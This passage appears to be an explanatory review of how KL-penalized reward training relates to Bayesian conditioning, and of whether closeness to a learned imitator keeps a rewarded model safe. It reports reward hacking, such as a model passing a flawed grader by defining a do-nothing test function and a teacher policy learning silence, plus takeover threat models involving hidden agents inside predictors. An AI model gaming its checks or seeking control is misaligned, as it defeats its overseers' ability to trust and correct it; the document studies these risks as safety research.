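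It is less obvious what the evidence represents. In the clearest example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At $\beta = 1$, $e^{r(x)}$ is that probability, and $\pi^*$ is the original model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. When the reward is a rater's score for helpfulness, $O$ is more of a formal device, a made-up event called "optimality" whose probability comes from the score. Almost any change to a model's probabilities counts as a Bayesian update if the reward can be chosen afterwards, so calling fine-tuning a Bayesian update is not very informative by itself. The result is informative because it specifies which update a given reward and a given $\beta$ produce.

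Bayesian statisticians often face a posterior (the distribution after the update) that they can't compute directly, and they look for the closest distribution of some manageable form. This is variational inference, and it leads to the same objective. For any candidate $\pi$, with $\beta = 1$,

$$\log P(O) = \log \sum_x \pi(x)\,\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)}}{\pi(x)} \;\ge\; \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)}}{\pi(x)} = \sum_x \pi(x)\, r(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

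The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the penalized reward, which is less than the left-hand side by exactly $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Raising the penalized reward therefore brings the model closer to the posterior. The derivation is an example of control as inference, an older approach that treats choosing an action as inferring what one would have done, given that the outcome was good.

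Korbak and colleagues think this view of fine-tuning is better than reward maximization, partly because it separates the choice of a target distribution from the later choice of how to reach it. If a chatbot must never curse, the target could be the original model's distribution with every text that contains a curse removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. The developer could reach that target by training the model, or by discarding outputs that contain a curse and sampling again.

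They also argue that the penalty explains why the method works. Training on reward without the penalty degenerates, while a related method that matches a target distribution and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning gets comparable results. The claim about degeneration is harder to maintain now that some developers of reasoning models recommend omitting the penalty.

### What survives the update, and how strong it can be

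Under this formula, two completions with equal rewards keep exactly the relative odds they had in the original model. If the original model wrote one correct proof nine times as often as another with the same reward, the optimal policy does too. A completion with an original probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. This supports a modest version of the imitation thesis, in which reward training reweights what the predictor could already write.

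The guarantee about zeros rarely applies, however. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every token some probability, although the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. Suppose a completion starts with probability $10^{-50}$ and its reward is one point higher than that of every other completion. At the optimum, it becomes the most likely output once $\beta$ falls below about 0.009. In practice, no training run would ever sample that completion, so its higher reward would not affect training.

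The word "conditioning" also understates how much the model changes when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, answer C in the example has a probability of 99.96%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how to use predictors safely, describes training with no penalty as an infinite update, which treats the reward as absolute truth. A strong enough Bayesian update amounts to maximizing the reward, so if an answer that merely fools the reward model has the highest reward, the updated model will favor that answer. The paper therefore recommends either a bounded reward, which limits how far the update can go, or a reward equal to the logarithm of a person's estimate of the probability that the output has some desired property.

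Several mild updates can also add up to a strong one, because each round's penalty limits only the change made in that round. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the reference model in RLHF is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which case the prior has already been through one round of post-training. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, compares the stages of training to the layers of a cake, with the posterior from each stage serving as the prior for the next. If a developer trains at $\beta = 1$, uses the result as the new reference model, and trains again on the same reward, the optimum is the same as after one round at $\beta = 0.5$. Answer C then has a probability of 26%, up from 6%.

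Right-or-wrong rewards, the usual kind in RLVR, are the same for all correct answers, so shrinking $\beta$ can't single out a best one. Dymetman shows that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the original model conditioned on being correct. If the original model is right 10% of the time, the KL divergence of this conditioned model from the original is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

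The same $\beta$ can lead to very different success rates in different models. A target of 90% correct answers requires a $\beta$ of about 0.23 if the model starts at 10%, and 0.45 if it starts at 50%. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the target success rate and calculate $\beta$ from it.

### Training may not reach the optimum

The proof compares finished models and doesn't describe how gradient training gets from one to another. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why the average reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The optimum follows such a curve if rewards have a bell-shaped distribution under the original model, but the observation is about models partway through training, which the theorem doesn't cover.

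Dymetman built a small example to show how the trained model can differ from the optimum. It has 27 possible sequences of three tokens, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The original model is correct about 35% of the time. The trained model can't represent the ideal posterior because its last token can depend on the middle token but not on the first.

At $\beta = 0.2$, the model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences in which all tokens are the same. At $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on just one of them. The ideal posterior gives about 49% to the six correct sequences to which the model gave very little probability. Other settings of the same handicapped model come much closer to that posterior, but they give more wrong answers, and at small $\beta$ the objective depends mostly on correctness. When Dymetman removed the handicap, training still collapsed at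 small $\beta$ because the early push toward correct answers was so steep. A KL penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that training ends near the posterior, though a model with 27 outputs can't show how severe the problem is in a large network.

Larger models lose variety too. Dymetman cites several studies in which RLVR made a model more likely to be right on one attempt but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts, sometimes less likely than the base model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats this loss of variety, known as mode collapse, as a sign that trained models depart from the theoretical limit, perhaps in other ways as well. It suggests that mode collapse happens because RLHF penalizes a model for writing things people dislike, which the model can avoid by repeating a few safe answers. Pretraining instead penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything people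 write, so the model learns to cover everything. The paper adds that mode collapse might even help safety, since a base model spreads its probability so widely that it sometimes produces text no human would write.

Researchers disagree about whether the optimum keeps enough variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every completion keeps a nonzero probability if it had one originally, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. *MIRO* (2025), a paper on image generation, cites a proof by GX-Chen and colleagues that such training causes collapse by construction, because in common settings the target concentrates its probability on a single high-reward region. These results are compatible, because "nonzero" is a weak guarantee. In the example with the crashing program, answer A has a probability of about two in ten million at $\beta = 0.1$, so users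 would almost never see it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing expected reward and the penalty only counteracts it, so the balance depends on careful tuning.

Some developers omit the penalty. GRPO, the group-comparison method behind DeepSeek R1, originally included one, but Dymetman cites 2025 papers by Liu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues that advocate dropping it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. With right-or-wrong rewards and no penalty, every model that is always correct gets the same score, whether it keeps all the variety of the original model or has memorized one answer per question. The objective therefore no longer specifies a posterior, and the result depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

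A developer can also keep a model close to its predecessor without an explicit penalty, by taking small steps or stopping early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses an experiment by Gao and colleagues that compared a KL penalty with early stopping. At a given distance from the predecessor, the model trained with the penalty scored higher on the reward model but no higher on the true reward. The paper presents this as a hint that the choice of method may not matter much in practice, but expresses doubt that the theorem still holds without an explicit penalty. That seems right. A model kept close in another way may well resemble a conditioned predictor, but whether it does is an empirical question that the proof doesn't settle.

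### Conditioning on a good answer, or on who is writing

The theorem is that the best model for the penalized objective is a posterior. In his thesis, Korbak warns against confusing this with the stronger claim that the models developers actually get from RLHF still work as predictors, conditioned on something, and have not turned into some other kind of agent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this stronger claim the RLHF conditioning hypothesis.

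Even if the hypothesis is true, it can be hard to tell what the model is conditioned on. If the reward is 1 when a camera image contains a cat and 0 otherwise, maximizing it amounts to conditioning on the image containing a cat. A reward for helpfulness is more ambiguous. The trained model might predict what a very helpful AI would write, or what an AI pretending to be helpful would write, and both predictions could score equally well in training.

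Marks and colleagues make a different claim, which is about the author of the text. In their account, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over personas that the Assistant might have. Each training example, with input $x$ and output $y$, is then evidence about which persona $c$ is the right one:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer and 1% to it being a careless one. A careful programmer writes insecure code in response to an ordinary request 1% of the time, and a careless one does so 50% of the time. After one training example of insecure code, the probability that the Assistant is careless rises to 34%, and after a second, to 96%.

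The two kinds of conditioning lead to different predictions about prompts that never appear in training. The KL result concerns the probabilities of completions that receive a reward. On a prompt where nothing is rewarded, the penalty alone would favor leaving the original answers unchanged. The persona account predicts that training on insecure code will also change how the model talks about medicine or politics, because a careless or malicious author would write differently about those too. A network that uses the same weights for every prompt could behave this way, but the KL theorem doesn't predict it. The persona account therefore needs its own evidence, such as experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example leads to broad bad behavior.

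### Which gains are new abilities?

Reward training is elicitation, meaning that it makes a model reliably show an ability it already had, if it only reweights what the model could already write. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the formula to determine when this is the case. They define each answer's energy as minus its reward and minimize the average energy plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. This sum resembles free energy in physics, and $\pi^*$ again minimizes it.

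Li and Liu fit supervised fine-tuning into the same picture by finding the energy that would make the demonstrators' answers optimal. That energy is $-\beta \log\,[p_{\text{demo}}(y)/p_0(y)]$, where $p_{\text{demo}}$ is how often demonstrators give an answer and $p_0$ is how often the original model does. An answer that demonstrators give more often than the model has low energy. As the model's probability of giving that answer approaches zero, the logarithm grows without limit, and the training can no longer be described as reweighting the model's existing answers. Li and Liu conclude that whether training creates an ability doesn't depend on whether it uses demonstrations or rewards. Demonstrations from a stronger model can teach a new ability, and training with rewards can merely bring out abilities the model already has.

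They depend on accessible support, the set of behaviors a model can practically produce with limited sampling and search. Some behaviors, such as following a format, are already common in the original model, and either kind of training makes them more reliable. Others are rare but appear over many attempts, and reward can make these common quite suddenly. In the example with the crashing program, the original model gives answer A 90 times as often as C, so C overtakes A at the optimum once $e^{2/\beta}$ exceeds 90, which happens when $\beta$ falls below about 0.44. A jump in a benchmark score could come from crossing such a threshold, without any new ability.

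Harder cases need a long run of unlikely steps, so complete successes almost never appear in ordinary sampling. Li and Liu think reinforcement learning can create abilities in these cases if a developer combines it with search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps. If a behavior never appears in either the demonstrations or the model's own attempts, the model needs new information to learn it.

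The paper reports no experiments and gives no single way to measure accessible support, which depends on the budget. In Byrnes's imagined 20-step problem, every step is easy to sample, but no realistic budget would be enough to sample a complete solution. Li and Liu would call solving it creation and Byrnes would not, which shows that the boundary is hard to draw. Li and Liu's proposal still suggests a useful test of any claimed new ability, which is to sample the original model many times and see whether the behavior appears.

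### Sampling from the posterior without training

If the optimal fine-tuned model is a posterior, it should be possible to sample from it without changing the original model's weights. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents built on models such as GPT-5.1, whose weights OpenAI doesn't release. The method, AMC, starts 15 attempts at a task in parallel. A small separate network, trained on earlier attempts, estimates how much reward each unfinished attempt will earn. At chosen steps, the program draws a new set of 15 from the current attempts, favoring those with higher estimates, so weak attempts tend to disappear and strong ones get copied. With a perfect estimator and unlimited attempts, this would sample exactly from the posterior.

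The AMC experiments covered online shopping (WebShop), science experiments in a text-based world (SciWorld) and crafting items by Minecraft-like rules (TextCraft). "Best of 15" means running 15 independent attempts and keeping the one with the highest reward. AMC's scores are also for the best of its 15 attempts.

| Task | Model | One attempt | Best of 15 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
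| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

AMC beat the best of 15 in five of the six cases, but most of the improvement over a single attempt came from having 15 attempts to choose from. It did worse on TextCraft with GPT-5.1. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the model's attempts were so good and so alike that the estimator learned little from them and discarded some promising ones.

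They also compared AMC with GRPO on SciWorld, using GRPO scores from another paper. With the same 3-billion-parameter model, AMC scored higher than GRPO once it had 25 attempts. Selecting among a fixed model's outputs can therefore match a reward-trained model on at least one benchmark, as one would expect if reward training mostly reweights those outputs. The comparison is loose, since AMC uses much more computation per task and uses the environment's own reward to pick its best attempt. It also doesn't show that the GRPO-trained model works by conditioning, because two methods can reach similar scores in different ways.

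When an agent's results depend partly on chance, conditioning on success also conditions on good luck. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose a safe option that always pays 1 or a gamble that pays 3 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. At $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy for the penalized objective gambles about 20% of the time, because it weighs the gamble by its average payoff of 0.3. If attempts are instead reweighted by their actual payoffs, about 85% are gambles. The equivalence between reward training and conditioning is exact for a single piece of text, where the model determines the whole outcome, but for an agent it holds only if the environment responds predictably. Hwang and colleagues avoid the issue in their notation by treating the environment's responses as part of the policy. A program in a simulator can run 15 gambles and keep the one that paid off, but an agent spending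 a customer's money must accept the first result.

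## Why closeness to a learned imitator may not keep a rewarded model safe

Developers also use the KL penalty as a safeguard against faulty rewards. If careful people almost never do some terrible thing, a model that stays close to how they act should rarely do it either, even when the reward favors it. This is true for some kinds of closeness. But the penalty usually keeps a language model close to a *prediction* of how people act, and staying close to that prediction may allow things that those people would never do.

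### What closeness can guarantee

The cleanest guarantee comes from the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Actions in that fraction keep their relative odds, and their probabilities grow by a factor of $1/q$. All other actions drop to zero, so for any event $A$,

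$$P_{\text{quantilizer}}(A) \le \frac{1}{q}\, P_{\text{trusted}}(A)$$

Suppose a human trader has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing the market. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of that trader's plans has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so, no matter how bad its utility function is.

The best policy under a KL penalty has a similar limit, because it multiplies each original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no probability can grow by a factor of more than $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A fixed KL budget is looser, since KL divergence is an average and a model can use its whole budget on one event. A budget of 10 nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 76%, whereas a quantilizer 10 nats from its trusted distribution can raise it only to 2.2%.

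Even the quantilizer's bound weakens when an agent makes many choices in a row. *SPoRt* (2025), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, shows that if each step can multiply an action's probability by at most $\alpha$, then $T$ steps can multiply the probability of a violation by up to $\alpha^T$. If the probability can double at each of 20 steps, that factor is about a million, and the bound no longer guarantees anything about the market crash.

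Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that the guarantee on overall performance requires an upper limit on how much good an action can do that the utility function doesn't measure. Without that limit, large unmeasured benefits in the demonstrations could hide equally large unmeasured harms, and the quantilizer might select the harmful actions. Carey also trained approximate quantilizers on human play in three simulated tasks. The quantilizers achieved a better true score than reward maximizers in all three, but clearly beat plain imitation in only one.

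A commenter on the forum post *Explained Simply* suggests a practical version for language models that draws many samples from a base model and picks at random from the best. The commenter adds that this works if one trusts the base model to predict the safe distribution correctly.

### The gap between people and a prediction of them

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this trust is misplaced. They distinguish three policies: the trusted policy of the human demonstrators, the imitator that learned to predict them, and the final model, which maximizes reward while staying close to the imitator.

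In a simple example, a policy can either act or refrain, and the trusted policy never acts. The imitator acts with 5% probability, and the final model copies it exactly, so the KL divergence of the final model from the imitator is zero. The imitator is also a good predictor by the usual standard, since the divergence of the trusted policy from the imitator is $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05 nats. Yet the divergence of the final model from the trusted policy is infinite, because the final model sometimes acts and the trusted policy never does.

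The KL penalty limits the first of these divergences and pretraining keeps the second small, but neither limits the third, which is the one that matters for safety.

The imitator's 5% may be a reasonable estimate. If a predictor starts out regarding every rate of acting as equally likely, then sees the demonstrator refrain 18 times in a row, Bayes' rule gives a 1 in 20 chance that the demonstrator will act next time. More such observations would lower that figure, but only if they came from similar situations. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor has to remain uncertain about what the demonstrator would do, and a model that seeks reward can exploit that uncertainty.

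### How little a new event needs to cost

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that might be generating the actions it observes. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler explanations count for more. Bayes' rule then shifts weight toward the programs that predict well. The imitator's prediction, $\xi$, is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

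Let $U$ be the reward function, $h$ the history so far, and $E$ an event that has just happened for the first time. $K$ stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. For any value $v$ below the best achievable one, Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy $\pi$ achieves more than $v$ from then on, at a total cost of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \le \Delta \text{ bits}, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d$$

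The constant $d$ covers the code for a search procedure and a few conditional statements. The third term accounts for the target value at which the search stops, and one can often choose $v$ to make that value simple.

The proof uses a modified copy of each program in the imitator's mixture. The copy behaves like the original until $E$ happens, then searches for a high-reward policy and follows it. The modification adds at most $\Delta$ bits to the program's length, so the copy starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. Before $E$, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favor one over the other. When $E$ happens, programs that predict a switch to maximizing reward therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight. Making this switch adds at most $\Delta$ bits in total to a model's divergence from the imitator, however long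 the model continues.

The bound has no term for the amount of human data or for how the humans behaved. More data helps only by using up simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of a logarithm. The proof uses events of the form "step $T$ has arrived". Some very large numbers, such as a trillion, have short descriptions, so there is always a simple milestone ahead, and the model can imitate people without penalty until it gets there.

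The danger arises only if near-maximal reward requires something bad, such as taking control of the reward signal, and the model can find that strategy. The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists within the budget but doesn't show that training would find it.

The size of $\Delta$ also matters. A few hundred characters of code come to about 2,000 bits, far more than the 14 to 29 bits per conversation that Cohen and colleagues allowed in their experiment. The theorem therefore guarantees very little for a short chat with a tight KL limit. It matters more for an agent that runs for a long time. With a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, a one-time divergence of 2,000 bits (1,386 nats) subtracts about 139 units of reward. An agent that gains an extra half unit per step by switching would make up that loss in fewer than 300 steps.

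Cohen and colleagues don't attribute the problem to KL divergence in particular. Total variation distance, another common measure, is the total amount of probability moved. A limit of 0.05 on it would let a model do something catastrophic 5% of the time even if the trusted policy never did. A finite KL divergence from the trusted policy itself would at least prevent the model from taking any action that the trusted policy would never take.

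### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether something similar happens in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, to write conversations between a teacher and a student. The unmodified base model wrote the student's lines, and a reward-trained policy wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the policy received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

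The researchers capped the teacher's total KL divergence from the base model at either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They chose a hard limit after failing to find a penalty that worked. A weak penalty stopped mattering once the model found a good strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning anything.

The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so a long exchange of silence collects many modest rewards. The policy used most of its allowed divergence from the base model in the first few turns to establish the silence. The base model then assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it added almost no divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more turns into the conversation. A limit of 10 nats was too small to allow that switch, and the teacher achieved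 silence less reliably.

In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teacher better than the teacher with a 10-nat divergence budget 85% of the time, and better than the one with a 20-nat budget 89% of the time. The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token. Silence remained about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget. The researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence, since the average per token can be low even when behavior changes early and stays changed.

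A model can be trained to produce a pattern every time that it originally produced once in 22,000 conversations, with a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the original model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real transcripts has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the trained model's teacher is probably further from real teachers than from the original model's imitation of them. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure how often such transcripts occur.

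The experiment supports one part of the theory, that reward training can push an imitator into a simple pattern for a small initial penalty. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing policies are especially simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. The conversations also contained no unprecedented event for the policy to wait for, and the resulting behavior was unhelpful rather than dangerous. The experiment consisted of six runs of one task and trained only a small network on top of Mixtral's internal activations, so it is a demonstration and can't show how common the problem is.

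### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is an imitator that is cautious when it is uncertain. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed one that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

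Suppose there are two plausible models of a demonstrator. Under one, the demonstrator never acts, and under the other, the demonstrator acts 10% of the time. The cautious imitator never acts, refrains 90% of the time, and asks for help the other 10%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that found both models equally plausible would act 5% of the time.

If the correct model is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy whose KL divergence from the imitator is within a given limit is therefore within the same limit of the demonstrator. The imitator also needs help less often over time, because the sum over all time of the cube of its probability of asking is finite.

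Nobody knows how to build this at scale. For the imitator to have a 99% chance of always keeping the correct model, its plausibility threshold must be below 1% of that model's initial weight. If the demonstrator takes a long program to describe, that weight is tiny, so the imitator has to keep an enormous number of models, which will often disagree. Cohen and colleagues mention approximating this with several trained networks, but hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe could happen, since the networks might all miss the same possibility.

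Staying close to a learned imitator also limits what the system can do. In a LessWrong discussion titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that if we can extrapolate from past rewards, we can probably extrapolate from normal behavior too. The first answered that rewards extend further, because a person can recognize a cure for malaria without being able to take the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this and describe their plan as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

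Another way around the gap is to trust a particular model instead of the people it imitates. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a reference policy already known to be safe and uses data from it to limit how many times more likely any action can be under a new policy than under the reference. This makes sense for a model with a long record of safe use, but that record gives little evidence about situations the model has never encountered, which are the ones Cohen and colleagues worry about.

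### Errors in the reward

A KL penalty can fail even when the base model is entirely trustworthy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as true usefulness plus an error and ask how often the error is extremely large. Extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, but are much more common in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of financial returns.

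Raising an outcome's probability from a tiny $p$ to a larger but still small $a$ increases a model's KL divergence from its base model by about $a \ln(a/p)$ nats. Suppose a model produces answers whose reward error exceeds a million once in every 100,000 attempts, which adds at least 10 to its average reward. This change adds about 0.0003 nats if the base model's chance of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, a heavy tail, but about 10 nats if it is $e^{-t}$, a light tail. So when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model and being no more useful than before.

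Conditioning directly on a high reward doesn't help. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward's error is independent of usefulness and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average usefulness of answers above a reward threshold approaches that of all answers as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of usefulness but light-tailed, weakening the penalty for departing from the imitator increases usefulness without limit, provided that usefulness has no upper limit.

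Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the rewards from both seemed to be light-tailed. Scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve, and a search for high-scoring strings found nothing worth exploiting. Writing the best string 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the imitator and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. Light tails also aren't enough for safety, because the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of usefulness. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this is why an earlier study by Gao and colleagues found that true quality fell under heavy optimization.

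This problem can't occur when the reward has an upper limit, as the right-or-wrong reward in RLVR does. Otherwise, it mostly wastes training, since the model in the example behaves normally in all but one of 100,000 attempts, but it becomes dangerous if the exception is harmful.

Other researchers have tried different safeguards. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalizes changes in the situations an agent gets into rather than in its choice of actions, and finds that this can prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without producing the intended result. Kwa and colleagues note that KL divergence has the same weakness when it is used to compare situations. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers. The KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model, but training with the pessimistic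 one worked better without the penalty.

### Tests of the penalty on reward hacking

An ordinary KL penalty can stop a real exploit, but it has a drawback. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. A solution could get full marks by defining its own test function that did nothing. The table gives results under the system prompt used in training.

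| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| Reward, no KL penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Reward, ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| Reward, KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated both the hacking and most of the improvement. The last method in the table penalizes the model for changing how it responds without a system prompt and leaves it freer to change under the training prompt. It kept nearly all of the improvement, although accuracy varied by several points between runs.

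This is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which is about a penalty that an agent incurs once and makes up for over a long life. Here, the starting model essentially never used the exploit, so using it incurred a large penalty, and the model incurred that penalty again on each programming problem because each was a separate short task.

Other experiments show that training can depart in either direction from what the optimum predicts. The KL-penalized optimum preserves the odds between equally rewarded answers, so a flawed checker shouldn't change the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems without a KL penalty and compared the results with that prediction. At first, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer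 for each problem, training reduced the share to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems made that answer less likely. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the share ended at 16% on average, though it fell in half of the ten runs. With triple the learning rate, it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that replacing the reference model several times during training led to significantly higher true reward than a single round, although the scores from the reward model were similar. In theory, the replacements should only weaken the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The paper attributes the improvement to the path that training takes.

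Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no method using only the model and the checker, including every penalty of this kind, can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking the loss of right ones. The checker's verdicts would be the same whichever accepted answers were correct, so any adjustment that makes one group of them rarer could be suppressing the correct ones. The paper proposes having someone audit a sample of the accepted answers, and in its experiments even partial auditing reduced accepted errors and increased correctness. Like the imitator that asks for help, auditing relies on information that neither the reward nor the imitator contains.

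## Arguments that a hidden agent could arise inside a predictor

Some researchers think a predictor could be dangerous even without being trained on rewards, because learning to predict people might produce an agent with its own goals inside the network. Cohen and Hutter reject this idea in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). Michael Cohen's optimism applies only to systems that do nothing but imitate. He also led the work on how training an imitator on rewards can lead it to exploit gaps in its own knowledge of people.

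### No human has taken control of humanity

The basic argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be easy to distinguish from a person. Since training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from people, Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts such a catastrophe should have to justify every step leading to it.

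The first premise is weaker than it looks, because nobody has ever had the opportunity to conquer the world, and how people behave without that opportunity is poor evidence of what they would do with it. The second premise is still a reason to doubt extinction, since most people with that much power wouldn't want everyone dead, but it doesn't make tyranny less likely.

The argument also assumes that the imitator still resembles people in situations its training data didn't cover. The cautious imitator Cohen and colleagues designed in 2022 has a guarantee of this kind, but ordinary language models don't. Still, random errors rarely produce a competent plan for taking over the world, so a takeover would need something that organizes the errors toward a goal.

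Four of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer propose a hidden agent that would do this. (The other two are about an imitator that learns optimal behavior instead of human behavior, and one that continues a story about a superintelligent AI.)

### A subroutine that decides what to think about

In 2008, people often proposed building an "oracle" that would only answer questions and so wouldn't need any goals. Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Dreams of Friendliness* that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Very few possible outputs are superintelligent answers, and he argued that to find them the system has to choose what information to acquire, which problem-solving strategies to use and how to improve its own code. He considered such powerful optimization dangerous in any system that doesn't share human values, even one that only "wants to answer questions".

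Cohen and Hutter argue that a hidden agent could arise inside an imitator. Accurate prediction sometimes requires choosing where to direct attention, and those choices serve the goal of accuracy. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and all its resources. In their account, the part of the network that directs attention would realize this and try to take control.

Cohen and Hutter dispute the last two steps. They point out that making one accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, for which world domination is of little use. Their main reply is about what the subroutine would believe. To choose actions for their effects, it needs a model of those effects, and two models fit everything that has happened to it so far:

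- Its actions affect only the rest of the current computation, such as which earlier words the network examines.
- Its actions also affect a physical computer on Earth, and through it the outside world.

The second model is more complicated. The network needs a lot of information about Earth to predict people, but that information doesn't specify how each of the subroutine's options would change events outside the computer. The subroutine would have to add that connection without ever having observed one, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect on its surroundings until it produces an output. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the subroutine would settle on the simpler model and never look for a way to affect the world outside the computer.

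AlphaZero shows that a system can direct its attention toward a goal without having any goals about the wider world. Its search constantly chooses which moves to examine next in order to win, but it represents only the effects of those choices on a game board. The comparison with a language model is imperfect because AlphaZero, unlike a language model, was not trained on text about computers.

The reply is strong against the claim that pretraining is likely to produce such an agent. Yudkowsky was also describing a system that rewrites its own code, whereas most of the optimization in a language model happens during training, outside the network. The reply is weaker for software agents, because their actions have visible effects outside the computation, and rewarding them for finishing tasks encourages learning about those effects.

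### Outside agents who shape the data

Paul Christiano's 2016 argument is about Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that considers every program and favors short ones. As Cohen and Hutter restate it, some of these programs simulate whole universes, and some of those universes contain intelligent beings. The beings might work out that a predictor somewhere is considering programs like the one they live in. They could then pick some other world at random and broadcast data that resembles it.

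In a few programs, the broadcast happens to match human behavior on Earth exactly, so the predictor can't rule these programs out. At a critical moment, the beings insert a deliberate "mistake" designed to give them influence over our world, for instance by getting someone to build an AI that serves them. A predictor that took this hypothesis seriously would output the mistake.

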